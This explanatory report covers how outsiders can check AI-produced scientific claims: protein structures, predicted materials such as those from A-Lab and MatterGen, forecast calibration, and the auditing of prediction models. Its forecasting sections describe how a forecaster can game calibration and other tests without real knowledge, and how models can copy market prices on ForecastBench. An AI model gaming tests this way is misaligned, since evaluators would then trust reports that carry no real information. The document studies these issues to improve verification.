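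They also examined the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain and carry out much of a protein's chemistry. Among side chains that AlphaFold had predicted with a score of at least 70, 20% differed substantially from the deposited structure, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the data. Between two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%, so the natural flexibility of proteins explains only part of the disagreement. Errors were just as common among the amino acids important enough for the original experimenters to discuss by name in their papers, where 53 of 733 (7%) had incompatible side chains.

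These wrong predictions did very well on the quick tests. About 98% of their amino acids had main-chain angles in the normal range, compared with 97% in the deposited structures, and 0.2% of their side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5%. In one protein, AlphaFold gave very high confidence scores to a stretch of six amino acids whose predicted positions matched the density map poorly, while the deposited structure matched it closely. A reader with only the coordinates and the scores would have had no reason to doubt that stretch.

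The study used the 2021 version of AlphaFold, and later systems may do better. Experiments have limits too, since a protein in a crystal may take a different shape from the same protein in a cell. In one of the 102 cases, the density map was faint at the point of disagreement, which suggests that the protein moves there and that AlphaFold may have predicted one of several real shapes. The review *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold* notes that AlphaFold usually predicts a single shape and sometimes makes proteins look too rigid, because most of its training structures came from crystals.

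### Blind tests of structure prediction

A model may do well on a published structure because it saw that structure, or a closely related one, in training. To rule this out, every two years since 1994 the organisers of the CASP contest have asked researchers to predict structures that nobody has published yet. CASP (2026) describes the latest round, CASP17. Between May and August 2026, the organisers released the sequences of molecules whose structures experimenters were about to determine. More than 100 research centres sent in tens of thousands of predictions. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, compared the predictions with the measurements as these became available.

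Anyone can enter the blind test by submitting coordinates and a short description of the method, so a company could have its model tested without sharing the weights. The test would measure the model's error rate, which is a claim about the model, but outsiders could verify it from the outputs alone.

Structure predictions for single proteins have been good for several years. In *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues reported that at least one entrant in the 2024 round had correctly predicted the overall fold of each target. They called the problem nearly solved for single domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins. CASP's organisers found that modellers' estimates of their accuracy were consistently reliable, but they also saw signs of a plateau. They listed weak areas including antibodies attached to their targets, drug-like molecules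 attached to proteins, and RNA.

The organisers presented the 2026 results in Rome at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of their candidates. A ranking doesn't show how accurate the winning predictions were. Where prediction methods are still weak, as with immune complexes, even the winner's predictions could be too inaccurate for designing a drug.

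### When a material is stable in a calculation

Announcements of new materials often combine three claims: that a compound is stable according to a calculation, that somebody has made it, and that nobody had made it before. Each claim needs a different check.

The calculation usually uses density functional theory, an approximate method for calculating the energy of a material's electrons. A compound counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming other substances. Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom, where the pure elements count as 0. An AI system proposes a new compound, A₃B, with a calculated energy of −0.52 eV per atom. Its atoms could instead form AB and leftover A, with half of the atoms in each. That mixture would have an energy of −0.50 eV per atom, slightly higher than A₃B's, so A₃B counts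 as stable.

Suppose another compound, A₂B, is added at −0.80 eV. The atoms of A₃B could then form A₂B and leftover A, with three quarters of the atoms in A₂B, for an energy of −0.60 eV. This is below A₃B's −0.52 eV, so A₃B should decompose. The boundary formed by the lowest-energy mixtures is called the convex hull, and a new compound is stable if it lies on or below the hull of the competing materials.

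Anyone with enough computing power can repeat such a calculation without the AI system that proposed the compound. But the answer can change when somebody finds a competitor that was missing from the list, and the energies contain errors. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, looked up 31 proposed compounds that appeared in more than one of three large public databases. For 14 of them, one database placed the compound below the hull and another placed it above.

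An error can also be in the calculated energy of a competing compound rather than the proposed one. Calculations place LaMnO₃ 0.12 eV per atom above the hull, which implies that it is unstable, although chemists have made it many times. This error makes a related compound, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, look stable. When a robotic laboratory in Berkeley tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, every attempt produced LaMnO₃.

AI can generate such predictions in huge numbers. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced up to 2.2 million new stable crystals, found with its GNoME system. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who examined the list and found little evidence for compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

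### Whether A-Lab made its materials

At A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products with X-rays, while AI models choose the recipes and interpret the measurements. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. Chemistry World reported that Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, had doubts soon after the paper came out.

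Palgrave and others set out their objections in a detailed re-analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Their argument depends on how X-rays reveal what is in a powder. A crystal contains evenly spaced layers of atoms, and X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers a distance d apart when they arrive at an angle θ that satisfies

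λ = 2d sin θ

In a chart of the reflections against the angle 2θ, the peak positions therefore give the spacings between layers. Chemists calculate the peaks a proposed structure would produce and compare them with the measured peaks.

One of A-Lab's targets was Mg₃NiO₄. In the predicted structure, the magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate positions in a regular arrangement that repeats every 4.20 Å. Copper X-rays have a wavelength of 1.54 Å, so sin θ = 1.54 / (2 × 4.20) = 0.183, and the diffraction pattern should have a peak at 2θ = 21.1°. If the two metals share the same positions at random, this peak disappears. The diffraction pattern A-Lab published has no peak there.

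Leeman and colleagues concluded that the powder was a blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for many years. The size of the crystal's repeating unit supports this conclusion. It is 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in nickel oxide, so in a blend with one quarter nickel it should be about 4.203 Å, the value A-Lab reported.

They went through all 36 compounds that the paper had counted as full successes and found at least one problem with 35. The problems overlap:

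- For 24 compounds, nothing showed that the elements occupied separate positions as predicted, and a disordered version was already known.
- For 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly, often missing strong peaks.
- For 8, the structure that A-Lab fitted to the data was not the one it had predicted.
- Another 3 were correctly identified but already in the literature.

X-ray diffraction cannot always show whether the metal atoms in a compound are ordered or disordered. Five of the targets were oxides of lead and antimony in which another metal replaces some of the antimony. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions of the tin compound have nearly identical patterns. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five compounds in the 1980s, and Leeman and colleagues argue that nobody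 should infer a new substance when a known one explains the data. Di Gianluca and colleagues had the same difficulty with iron and cobalt. In two of their samples, the peaks that would reveal an ordered arrangement would have had at most 0.04% of the intensity of the strongest peak.

The critics had no access to A-Lab's AI models, but access would hardly have helped, since the question was what the powder contained. They needed the diffraction data, which had not been published as files, so they recovered it from charts in the paper's supplement. Their software had trouble reading the green dots that marked the measurements, so they traced the fitted curve and the difference curve and added the two. They acknowledge that the recovered data was lower in quality than the original, but it was good enough to repeat the analysis.

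Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied with an *Author Correction* in *Nature*, which had published the original paper. They explained that by "novel" they meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the rest by hand. The re-analysis, which reviewers checked, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and left 4 inconclusive, so the result is now 36 of 57. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, no longer has "novel" in its title.

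The two sides still count successes differently, though neither count supports the original claim of 41 new materials. Szymanski and colleagues accept a partly disordered version of a target as a success, because the databases they used can represent only ordered structures. A-Lab succeeded with most of its targets by that rule, but Leeman and colleagues can still say that it found nothing new. The two sides also disagree about some of the identifications. Szymanski and colleagues maintain in their correction that the data for all 36 compounds can be explained only if the target is present.

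### Whether a material is new

In 2025 Microsoft researchers presented MatterGen, an AI system that generates structures for new materials. To demonstrate it, they had it propose a compound, TaCr₂O₆, which a laboratory then made, although the tantalum and chromium atoms shared positions instead of taking separate ones. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists had already made this disordered form in 1971. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, adds that the compound was in MatterGen's training data.

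Juelsholt could show that the material was already known without access to the model's weights, because it had been reported in a public paper from 1971. Showing that the model had been trained on the material required the training data. If Microsoft had kept that data private, outsiders could still have rejected the claim of novelty, but they could not have determined whether the model had rediscovered the material or copied it.

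Confirming that a material is new is harder than showing that it isn't, because one earlier paper is enough to refute a claim of novelty, but no short certificate shows that such a paper doesn't exist. The usual method is to search the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which has about 200,000 entries, but this misses some known compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues screened out known compounds before they started, yet three of the compounds they made had already been reported. One of these was already in the database, but a second database that draws on it had labelled the compound "theoretical". They found the relevant papers only in a later, more thorough search.

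*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports a similar problem. The researchers made the target or another form of it in 9 of 16 attempts. Three of the nine were nearly identical to compounds already recorded as synthesized, so the answers were effectively in the training data. For another three, the crystal database held a similar structure.

### How often predicted materials form

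Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida carried out one of the most careful recent tests, using 34 three-element compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together in an electric arc, which is cheap and fast, then heated some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week. Eight of the 34 formed an ordered compound with either the predicted structure or a close alternative. Only three of the eight were entirely new compounds in a predicted structure: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si.

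The figures below vary greatly between studies. Those for two earlier tests, one led by Gautier and the other by Narayan, come from Di Gianluca and colleagues.

| Test | Targets | Made |
|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | One well-understood chemical family | 15 of 16 |
| A-Lab, as corrected | Mostly oxides and phosphates, with disordered versions counted | 36 of 57 |
| *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline* | Compounds from databases | 7 of 16 |
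| Di Gianluca and colleagues | Three-element compounds from databases | 8 of 34 |
| Narayan and colleagues | Sulfides and selenides | 0 of 15 |

A prediction that a compound is stable is weak evidence that anyone can make it, unless the reader knows how well the method works for that type of compound. Combining several predictions may give a more specific forecast. Eleven of the 34 Florida targets met three conditions: they were below the hull in one particular database, a model rated them unlikely to be disordered, and another calculation suggested that their atoms would not drift out of place. Eight of these eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers compared the conditions with results they already had, so the rule needs a test on new compounds before anyone can rely on it.

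The Florida group used Claude to run many of its analyses and search the literature. The group published the measurements and the files for each fit, so other chemists can repeat the analyses.

### Testing a synthesis route

A synthesis route is a recipe for a substance, with ingredients, quantities, temperatures and times. Software can reject some routes immediately. Atoms do not appear or vanish in a chemical reaction, so each element must balance. One of A-Lab's better recipes, for example, ends with the step

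2 CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ + CaO → 3 CaFe₂P₂O₉

Software can check that a proposed reaction is balanced. In 2 CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ + CaO → 3 CaFe₂P₂O₉, the last step of a route used by the automated laboratory A-Lab, both sides have 3 calcium, 6 iron, 6 phosphorus and 27 oxygen atoms. Software can also estimate whether a step releases energy, and this one releases about 0.077 eV per atom. A-Lab had first tried a route whose last step released only 0.008 eV per atom, and switching increased the yield by about 70%. A program can also reject a route that requires an ingredient nobody sells or a temperature the equipment can't reach.

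A balanced reaction that releases energy may still fail, for reasons that usually become clear only when somebody runs it. Szymanski and colleagues describe several causes of A-Lab's 17 failures. In 11 cases, some steps released so little energy that the reaction was too slow. Another target needed phosphate from an ingredient that evaporates above 450 °C, so the mixture lost phosphorus before it could react. A different target melted and then set as a glass instead of forming crystals.

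One successful run can confirm that a route works, provided that somebody identifies the product correctly. A failed run shows only that one recipe didn't work in one furnace on one occasion, and another recipe might. A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and only 30% of them produced their targets, although 63% of the targets eventually formed. When the researchers reground two of the failed products and heated them to a higher temperature, both targets formed by the researchers' criteria. One was the disputed Mg₃NiO₄.

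Suppose a chemist thinks there is a 50% chance that a compound can be made, and that any given recipe for a makeable compound works 30% of the time. After one recipe fails, the chance that the compound can be made is still about 41%. After five failures it is about 14%, if the recipes fail independently. If all five use the same unsuitable ingredient, their failures are little more evidence than a single failure. A claim that no route to a compound exists is therefore much harder to check than a claim that a particular route works.

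Checking a result can also take far less work than finding it. In 2026 OpenAI connected one of its models to an automated laboratory at the American company Ginkgo Bioworks to look for a cheaper way to produce proteins without living cells. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the system ran more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost by 40% compared with a published benchmark. Another laboratory could test the best recipe in a handful of reactions, without access to the model or the other results.

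Automation is also making the measurements cheaper. Scientific American reports that A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But the equipment is still expensive. An automated setup for studying the gut microbes of cattle cost $1 million and needs two staff, and a Ginkgo system at an American national laboratory cost $47 million. Most outsiders who want to check a claim would have to pay somebody else to run the experiment.

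### Laboratories that test anyone's designs

Ginkgo offers this as a service. Scientists anywhere can describe an experiment, receive a quote, and have the company's robots run it. A sceptic could use such a service to try a published recipe, and the developer of a closed model could get measurements that do not come from its own staff.

Protein-design contests test many people's designs under the same conditions. In 2024 the Swiss company Adaptyv Bio invited anyone to design a protein that binds to EGFR, a molecule on the surface of cells that is overactive in some cancers. Entrants submitted only a sequence of amino acids, and the company made the proteins and measured how strongly they bound. In the second round it tested 400 designs, and 53 bound to EGFR.

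The strength of binding has a standard measure, the dissociation constant K. If a designed protein is present at concentration c, and there is much more of it than of the target, the fraction of target molecules with the protein attached is

c / (c + K)

A smaller dissociation constant (K) means tighter binding. At a concentration of 1 nanomolar, a protein with a K of 1 nanomolar occupies half of the targets, while one with a K of 1,000 nanomolar occupies about 0.1%. Testers don't need to know whether a person or an AI system designed the sequence.

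A successful binding test confirms only that the designed protein binds its target in that test. The design may come with a predicted structure showing exactly where the protein attaches, and that prediction could be wrong even if the protein binds tightly. Checking it would require X-ray crystallography or cryo-electron microscopy of the two molecules bound together. Only clinical trials could show whether the protein helps patients.

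## Probabilities and forecasts

A single outcome can't show whether a probability was right, though a single successful run can show that a recipe works. A forecast that a dam has a 3% chance of failing, for example, allows for both outcomes. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Pomatto (2021) points out in *Testable forecasts* that an observer needs a statistical test for anything in between.

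A single outcome is still some evidence. If one forecaster gave rain a 90% chance and another gave it 60%, rain multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Small factors like this multiply over many days, so outsiders can check a long series of forecasts even though they can't check any one of them. They need only the forecasts and the outcomes, so the model can stay closed. The developer must publish every forecast in advance, since it could otherwise release only the successes.

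### Scoring forecasts

The usual way to grade a series of forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The overall score is the average over all the forecasts, and lower is better.

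This score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, a forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Some scores that look reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 70% but only 0.30 from reporting 100%, and so would do best by claiming certainty.

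### Calibration and informativeness

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Many experts are poorly calibrated. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote the political scientist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts that experts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, while pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

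Being calibrated doesn't require knowing much. Foster and Vohra compare three forecasters in a place where it rains exactly every second day:

| Forecast | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0% before dry days, 100% before wet days | Yes | 0 |
| 10% before dry days, 90% before wet days | No | 0.01 |

The last forecaster isn't calibrated, because it never rains after a 10% forecast, but these forecasts are more useful for planning a picnic than a constant 50%. The Brier score reflects both calibration and usefulness. One part measures miscalibration, which is 0.01 for the last forecaster and 0 for the others. The rest measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast, which is 0.25 for the constant forecaster and 0 for the others.

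A Brier score is hard to interpret alone, because it also depends on how predictable the events are. A score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect for the toss of a fair coin. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Proper scores are therefore good for comparing forecasters who answered the same questions, but they can't show that a single forecaster's probabilities are right.

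### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose an AI system gives an 80% chance to each of a series of unrelated events, and a tester suspects that the true figure is 70%. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting the forecasts if they are accurate, and an 80% chance of rejecting them if the suspicion is right. If p₀ is the stated probability and p₁ the suspected one, the number of events required is roughly

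n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.7, n is about 110. If the forecasts are accurate, about 88 of the 110 events should happen, compared with 77 if the true chance is 70%. The tester would reject the forecasts if fewer than about 81 happened.

Small probabilities take longer to check. A tester needs about 800 events to tell a stated 1% from a true 2%. About 8 of them would occur if the probability were 1%, and about 16 if it were 2%.

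If the 1% is the annual chance that a particular dam will fail, this test would take 800 years. A tester could instead watch 800 dams for one year, but a single storm might break several of them, so the outcomes would not be independent. This would also check only the average estimate, and the estimate for any particular dam could still be far too low. Forecasts of rare, slow or unique events mostly can't be checked this way.

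Weather forecasting is close to ideal for this kind of check. Forecasters issue new probabilities every day and learn the outcome the next day. Many round to the nearest 10%, so the same forecast recurs often. If a model gives a town an 80% chance of rain on 30 days a year, collecting 110 such days takes less than four years. Combining distant towns could reduce this to months, but neighbouring towns help less because they share the same weather.

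For questions with varying probabilities, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* suggests that telling forecasters apart reliably takes on the order of 100 questions.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to choose some forecasts partly at random, because a fixed rule would be badly miscalibrated if it rained whenever the rule gave a chance of rain below 50% and stayed dry otherwise. No sequence of weather can reliably mismatch randomized forecasts in this way.

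Foster and Vohra's 2011 review proves a version of the result by imagining a game in which Nature chooses the weather to make the forecaster look as miscalibrated as possible:

1. Suppose Nature has to reveal its strategy first, including the odds of any dice it will roll. The forecaster can then work out each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%, and will be nearly calibrated.
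2. By a theorem of John von Neumann, in a finite game like this one a player who can randomise does as well on average choosing first as choosing second.
3. So the forecaster can choose a randomised method in advance, without knowing Nature's strategy, and still expect to be nearly calibrated.

A tester might try a harder test by checking calibration only on selected days. Suppose the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, and also on odd-numbered and even-numbered days. But it always rains after two dry days, so a tester who checks only the days that follow two dry days will see that 50% is wrong. Such tests still don't solve the general problem. Foster and Vohra describe a later proof that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass every test of this type that a computer program could carry out.

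Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result far beyond calibration. Suppose a test has these properties:

- it uses only the forecasts and the outcomes;
- it gives a verdict after a finite number of days;
- it passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are.

Then someone who knows nothing about the weather can forecast in a way that passes the test at least 95% of the time, whatever the outcomes. The same holds for any other percentage. The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the test, can randomise and has unlimited computing power. Keeping the test secret may not help, because a random choice among such tests is itself a test of the same kind.

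Pomatto gives an example of a test that an ignorant forecaster can game. The forecaster assigns a probability to every possible sequence of wet and dry days over ten days, and passes if the actual sequence was more probable under these forecasts than under a benchmark. If the benchmark treats each day as the toss of a fair coin, it gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible, and give each of the others 1/1,023. The forecaster then passes unless the chosen sequence occurs. Because it was chosen at random, the probability of that is 1 in 1,024 whatever the weather.

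The tester could block this trick by requiring the forecaster's probability to be at least 20 times the benchmark's. But if the weather really behaved like a fair coin, an expert who said so would fail. Sandroni's third condition rules out such a test.

#### Forecasts for days that never happened

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, showed that ignorant forecasters can still be sure of passing a wide class of tests that use only next-day forecasts, even if the tester can wait forever before accepting them. Some tests avoid this problem, but they also need predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed one that requires the forecaster to hand over a complete theory at the start, including its forecast after every possible sequence of weather.

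Someone with a frozen copy of the model could compute what it would have forecast if the previous week had gone differently, which a list of published forecasts does not show. Access would therefore make a new kind of test possible. The test is still weaker than it sounds, because, as Olszewski and Sandroni note, an ignorant forecaster given any finite list of theories about how the data arise can find a strategy that will very probably pass if one of them is true.

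These theorems describe a forecaster who deliberately tries to pass a calibration test, and they don't show that AI systems do this. But a developer that adjusts a model until its forecasts are calibrated may produce a similar result without intending to deceive anyone. A good calibration chart is therefore weak evidence that a model's forecasts contain much information about the events.

### Escapes from the theorems

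Comparing rival forecasters can reveal errors that a calibration test misses. Where it rains every second day, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated. But if a rival correctly says 100% before every wet day, a tester can look at only those days and see that 50% was far too low. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart developed this idea into a test that checks each forecaster's calibration given what the others predicted. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a simple comparison can identify the better of two forecasters if one of them knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra report that if neither knows them, both can produce false forecasts that pass such a comparison, so winning one does not prove that a forecaster knows the probabilities.

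Another solution is to assume something about the events. If everybody agrees that a coin has a fixed bias, a forecaster has to name the bias in advance, and someone who guesses will probably be wrong. Pomatto works out when this approach succeeds in general. The tester lists the theories that could be true and averages their predictions to make a benchmark. If some such average is different enough from every theory on the list, there is a test that ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing. This avoids the problem with requiring a factor of 20, because the truth can't coincide with the benchmark. But the test may reject a correct forecaster if the true theory isn't on the list.

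Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, make the strong assumption that the order of events doesn't affect their probability, as with repeated tosses of one coin of unknown bias. They found a test that uses only forecasts and outcomes and that an ignorant forecaster can't game, but it needs an infinite series of events. With a finite series, an ignorant forecaster can still pass, even under this assumption.

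The theorems also set no limit on how much computing the ignorant forecaster can do. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) use this to design a test that reads wet and dry days as ones and zeros. The first part of the sequence encodes a whole number, and the rest encodes a list of its possible prime factors. A forecaster fails if the factors are correct but the forecaster gave them a tiny probability. An expert who knows the true probabilities will rarely fail, since events with a tiny true probability rarely happen. But anybody who could pass on every sequence without knowing the true probabilities could factor large numbers the same way, and nobody has published a fast way to factor them on an ordinary computer.

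Real weather doesn't encode factorisations, so this test is mainly of theoretical interest. Foster and Vohra still draw the practical lesson that one should be wary when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test. This applies to an outsider who checks a large closed model with a calibration chart.

### What more access can reveal

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies how much a tester gains from seeing more of the system that makes the predictions. In a hypothetical example, a medical board audits a program that estimates each patient's chance of surviving for five years. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or simulated ones. If the program gave a patient a 70% chance, the simulation records "survived" with 70% probability.

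The program is outcome indistinguishable if the board can't tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones. More exactly, Dwork and colleagues fix a set of tests and a small number ε. Each test takes a patient and an outcome and outputs yes or no. The program meets the standard if, for every test, the probability of a "yes" differs by at most ε between real and simulated outcomes.

They define four levels of access, each of which allows tests that the previous one doesn't. The errors in this table are illustrations.

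| Access | What the board sees | An error it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| None | Files and outcomes | Real smokers survive less often than simulated ones |
| Samples | Also the prediction for each patient | Of the smokers given an 80% chance, only 60% survive |
| Queries | Also predictions for any other patient, real or invented | Predictions are wrong for patients whose score jumps after a tiny change to one blood value |
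| Code | Also the program itself | Predictions are wrong for a rare kind of patient that the code handles by a special rule |

Without seeing predictions, the board can check whether the average prediction is right for each group of patients, a property called multi-accuracy. This check can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose every smoker has a 60% chance of surviving, but the program gives half of them 80% and the other half 40%. The average is correct, so the board may not notice the errors unless it can tell from the files who got which prediction. Once it sees the predictions, it can check calibration within each group (multi-calibration) and find both errors.

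The board can also query the program and use its answers to easier questions to check its answers to harder ones, which would otherwise take too much computing to check. Blum and Kannan's method of checking a program by asking it further questions relies on a similar idea.

Dwork and colleagues show that a program can pass every test in a set that uses samples while being only moderately more complicated than the tests. To pass tests that use queries, it may have to be vastly more complicated than the tests. Their proof assumes that counting the groups of mutual friends in a network is as hard as computer scientists believe. They conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the programs they audit, including the risk-prediction programs that American courts use.

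A company can allow much of this testing without disclosing its model's weights. It can publish predictions for a representative set of patients to allow sample tests, and answer auditors' questions to allow query tests. Only the last level requires the company to disclose the model itself.

Even a program that passes at every level can be wrong about individuals. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible test can tell them apart. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival will pass, although that isn't the true chance for any of them. Doctors with the same files and limited computing power couldn't do better, so the prediction may still be reasonable to use.

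### Checking without outcomes

An outsider can find some mistakes in a forecast before the outcome is known. If a model gives a 3% chance that a dam will fail next year and, when asked separately, a 2% chance that it will fail within ten years, at least one answer is wrong, because the ten years include next year.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) apply this idea to cases where people can't easily judge whether an answer is right. They found that a chess engine gave opposing assessments of equivalent positions. OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse over time, though a record can't get worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal record.

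Inconsistent probabilities can always be replaced with consistent ones that get a better Brier score whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance that it will stay dry, which adds up to 110%. Changing these to 55% and 45% lowers the total Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.41 to 0.405 if it rains and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it stays dry. So we can tell that the original pair was faulty without knowing the weather.

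But the improvement is tiny, and the new pair may still be far from the truth. A model that every day forecasts a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of a dry day in the Sahara is consistent. Developers can also adjust a model's answers to add up without giving it any new information about the weather. A consistency check can therefore prove that something is wrong, but it provides little evidence that the forecasts are right. The method also needs answers to several related questions, so it can't help if a company publishes a single probability and doesn't let outsiders query the model.

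### AI systems and professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems, which it calls bots, with professional forecasters on the same questions. It can score the forecasts once the outcomes are known, so it doesn't need to look inside the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 93.5% of the time, so the result is effectively a tie.

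The bot team trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 points in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten. The size of the gap also depends on how Metaculus selects the bots, since a team of all 274 trailed by about 12 points. A tie doesn't prove that the teams are equal, because scores vary so much from question to question that a modest difference could go undetected.

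Another comparison, ForecastBench, has caused more disagreement. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute argued in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models now match superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It argued that AI forecasts anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the news doesn't justify it.

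ForecastBench gives its entrants market prices for some questions, so a model could score well by copying them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the results for 527 forecasters as of 11 August. Among those with enough completed market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given. None convincingly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without this correction, about 25 of 500 forecasters who were no better than the market would pass a 5% test by luck.

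Whether copying is a problem depends on the claim. A copied market price can be a good forecast, and someone who only wants the chance of an event can reasonably use it. But a high score from copying doesn't support the claim that the model can forecast well by itself, and the model may do much worse on scientific questions that have no market.

### Probabilities for unobserved causes

Yoshua Bengio has proposed Scientist AI, a system that would answer questions with probabilities and have no goals of its own. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), it would assign probabilities to the unobserved causes of data as well as to future events. For example, it might give an 85% probability that a hidden crack is causing a dam to leak.

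*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system could work. Its training data would record most statements as claims made by a particular person, so that it would learn to estimate whether something is true and not just what people tend to say. It would be trained to give the probabilities that follow from the data and its starting assumptions, and the training would never reward an answer for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues call this predictor "honest", meaning that it is calibrated and doesn't choose its answers strategically. It could still be wrong if it had too little data or poor starting assumptions.

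If the training worked as intended, the system would have no motive to game a test the way Sandroni's ignorant forecaster does. But outsiders couldn't confirm this from its forecasts alone and would need evidence about how the developers trained the system, because a strategic forecaster could pass many of the same tests.

The system's forecasts of rain or elections could be scored in the usual way, but a good record on those wouldn't guarantee good estimates of hidden causes. An estimate about a crack inside a dam can't be scored unless somebody opens up the dam. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system could also return the intermediate statements behind its answer, some of which might be easier to check. If one statement is that the crack should raise the water pressure at a particular point, an engineer can put a gauge there.

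## Causal claims

A causal claim is about what would happen if somebody intervened, for example by giving patients a drug they wouldn't otherwise take. A forecast can be accurate even if nobody knows what causes what. When many people carry umbrellas in the morning, it often rains in the afternoon, but handing out umbrellas won't make it rain. Observational data, which researchers collect without intervening, can fit a causal claim and its denial equally well, so an outsider may have all the data and still be unable to check the claim.

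### Two coins

A hypothetical machine displays two numbers, X and Y, once a day. There are two models of how it works. In model A, a fair coin sets X to 0 or 1, and Y copies X. In model B, a hidden fair coin sets both numbers to 0 or both to 1. Under either model, the display reads 0 and 0 on about half the days and 1 and 1 on the rest, so nobody can tell from the display which model is right.

The models differ when someone forces X to be 1. In model A, Y is then always 1, because it copies X. In model B, Y still follows the hidden coin, so it is 1 only half the time. "X causes Y" is therefore true in A and false in B, although the observed data are identical.

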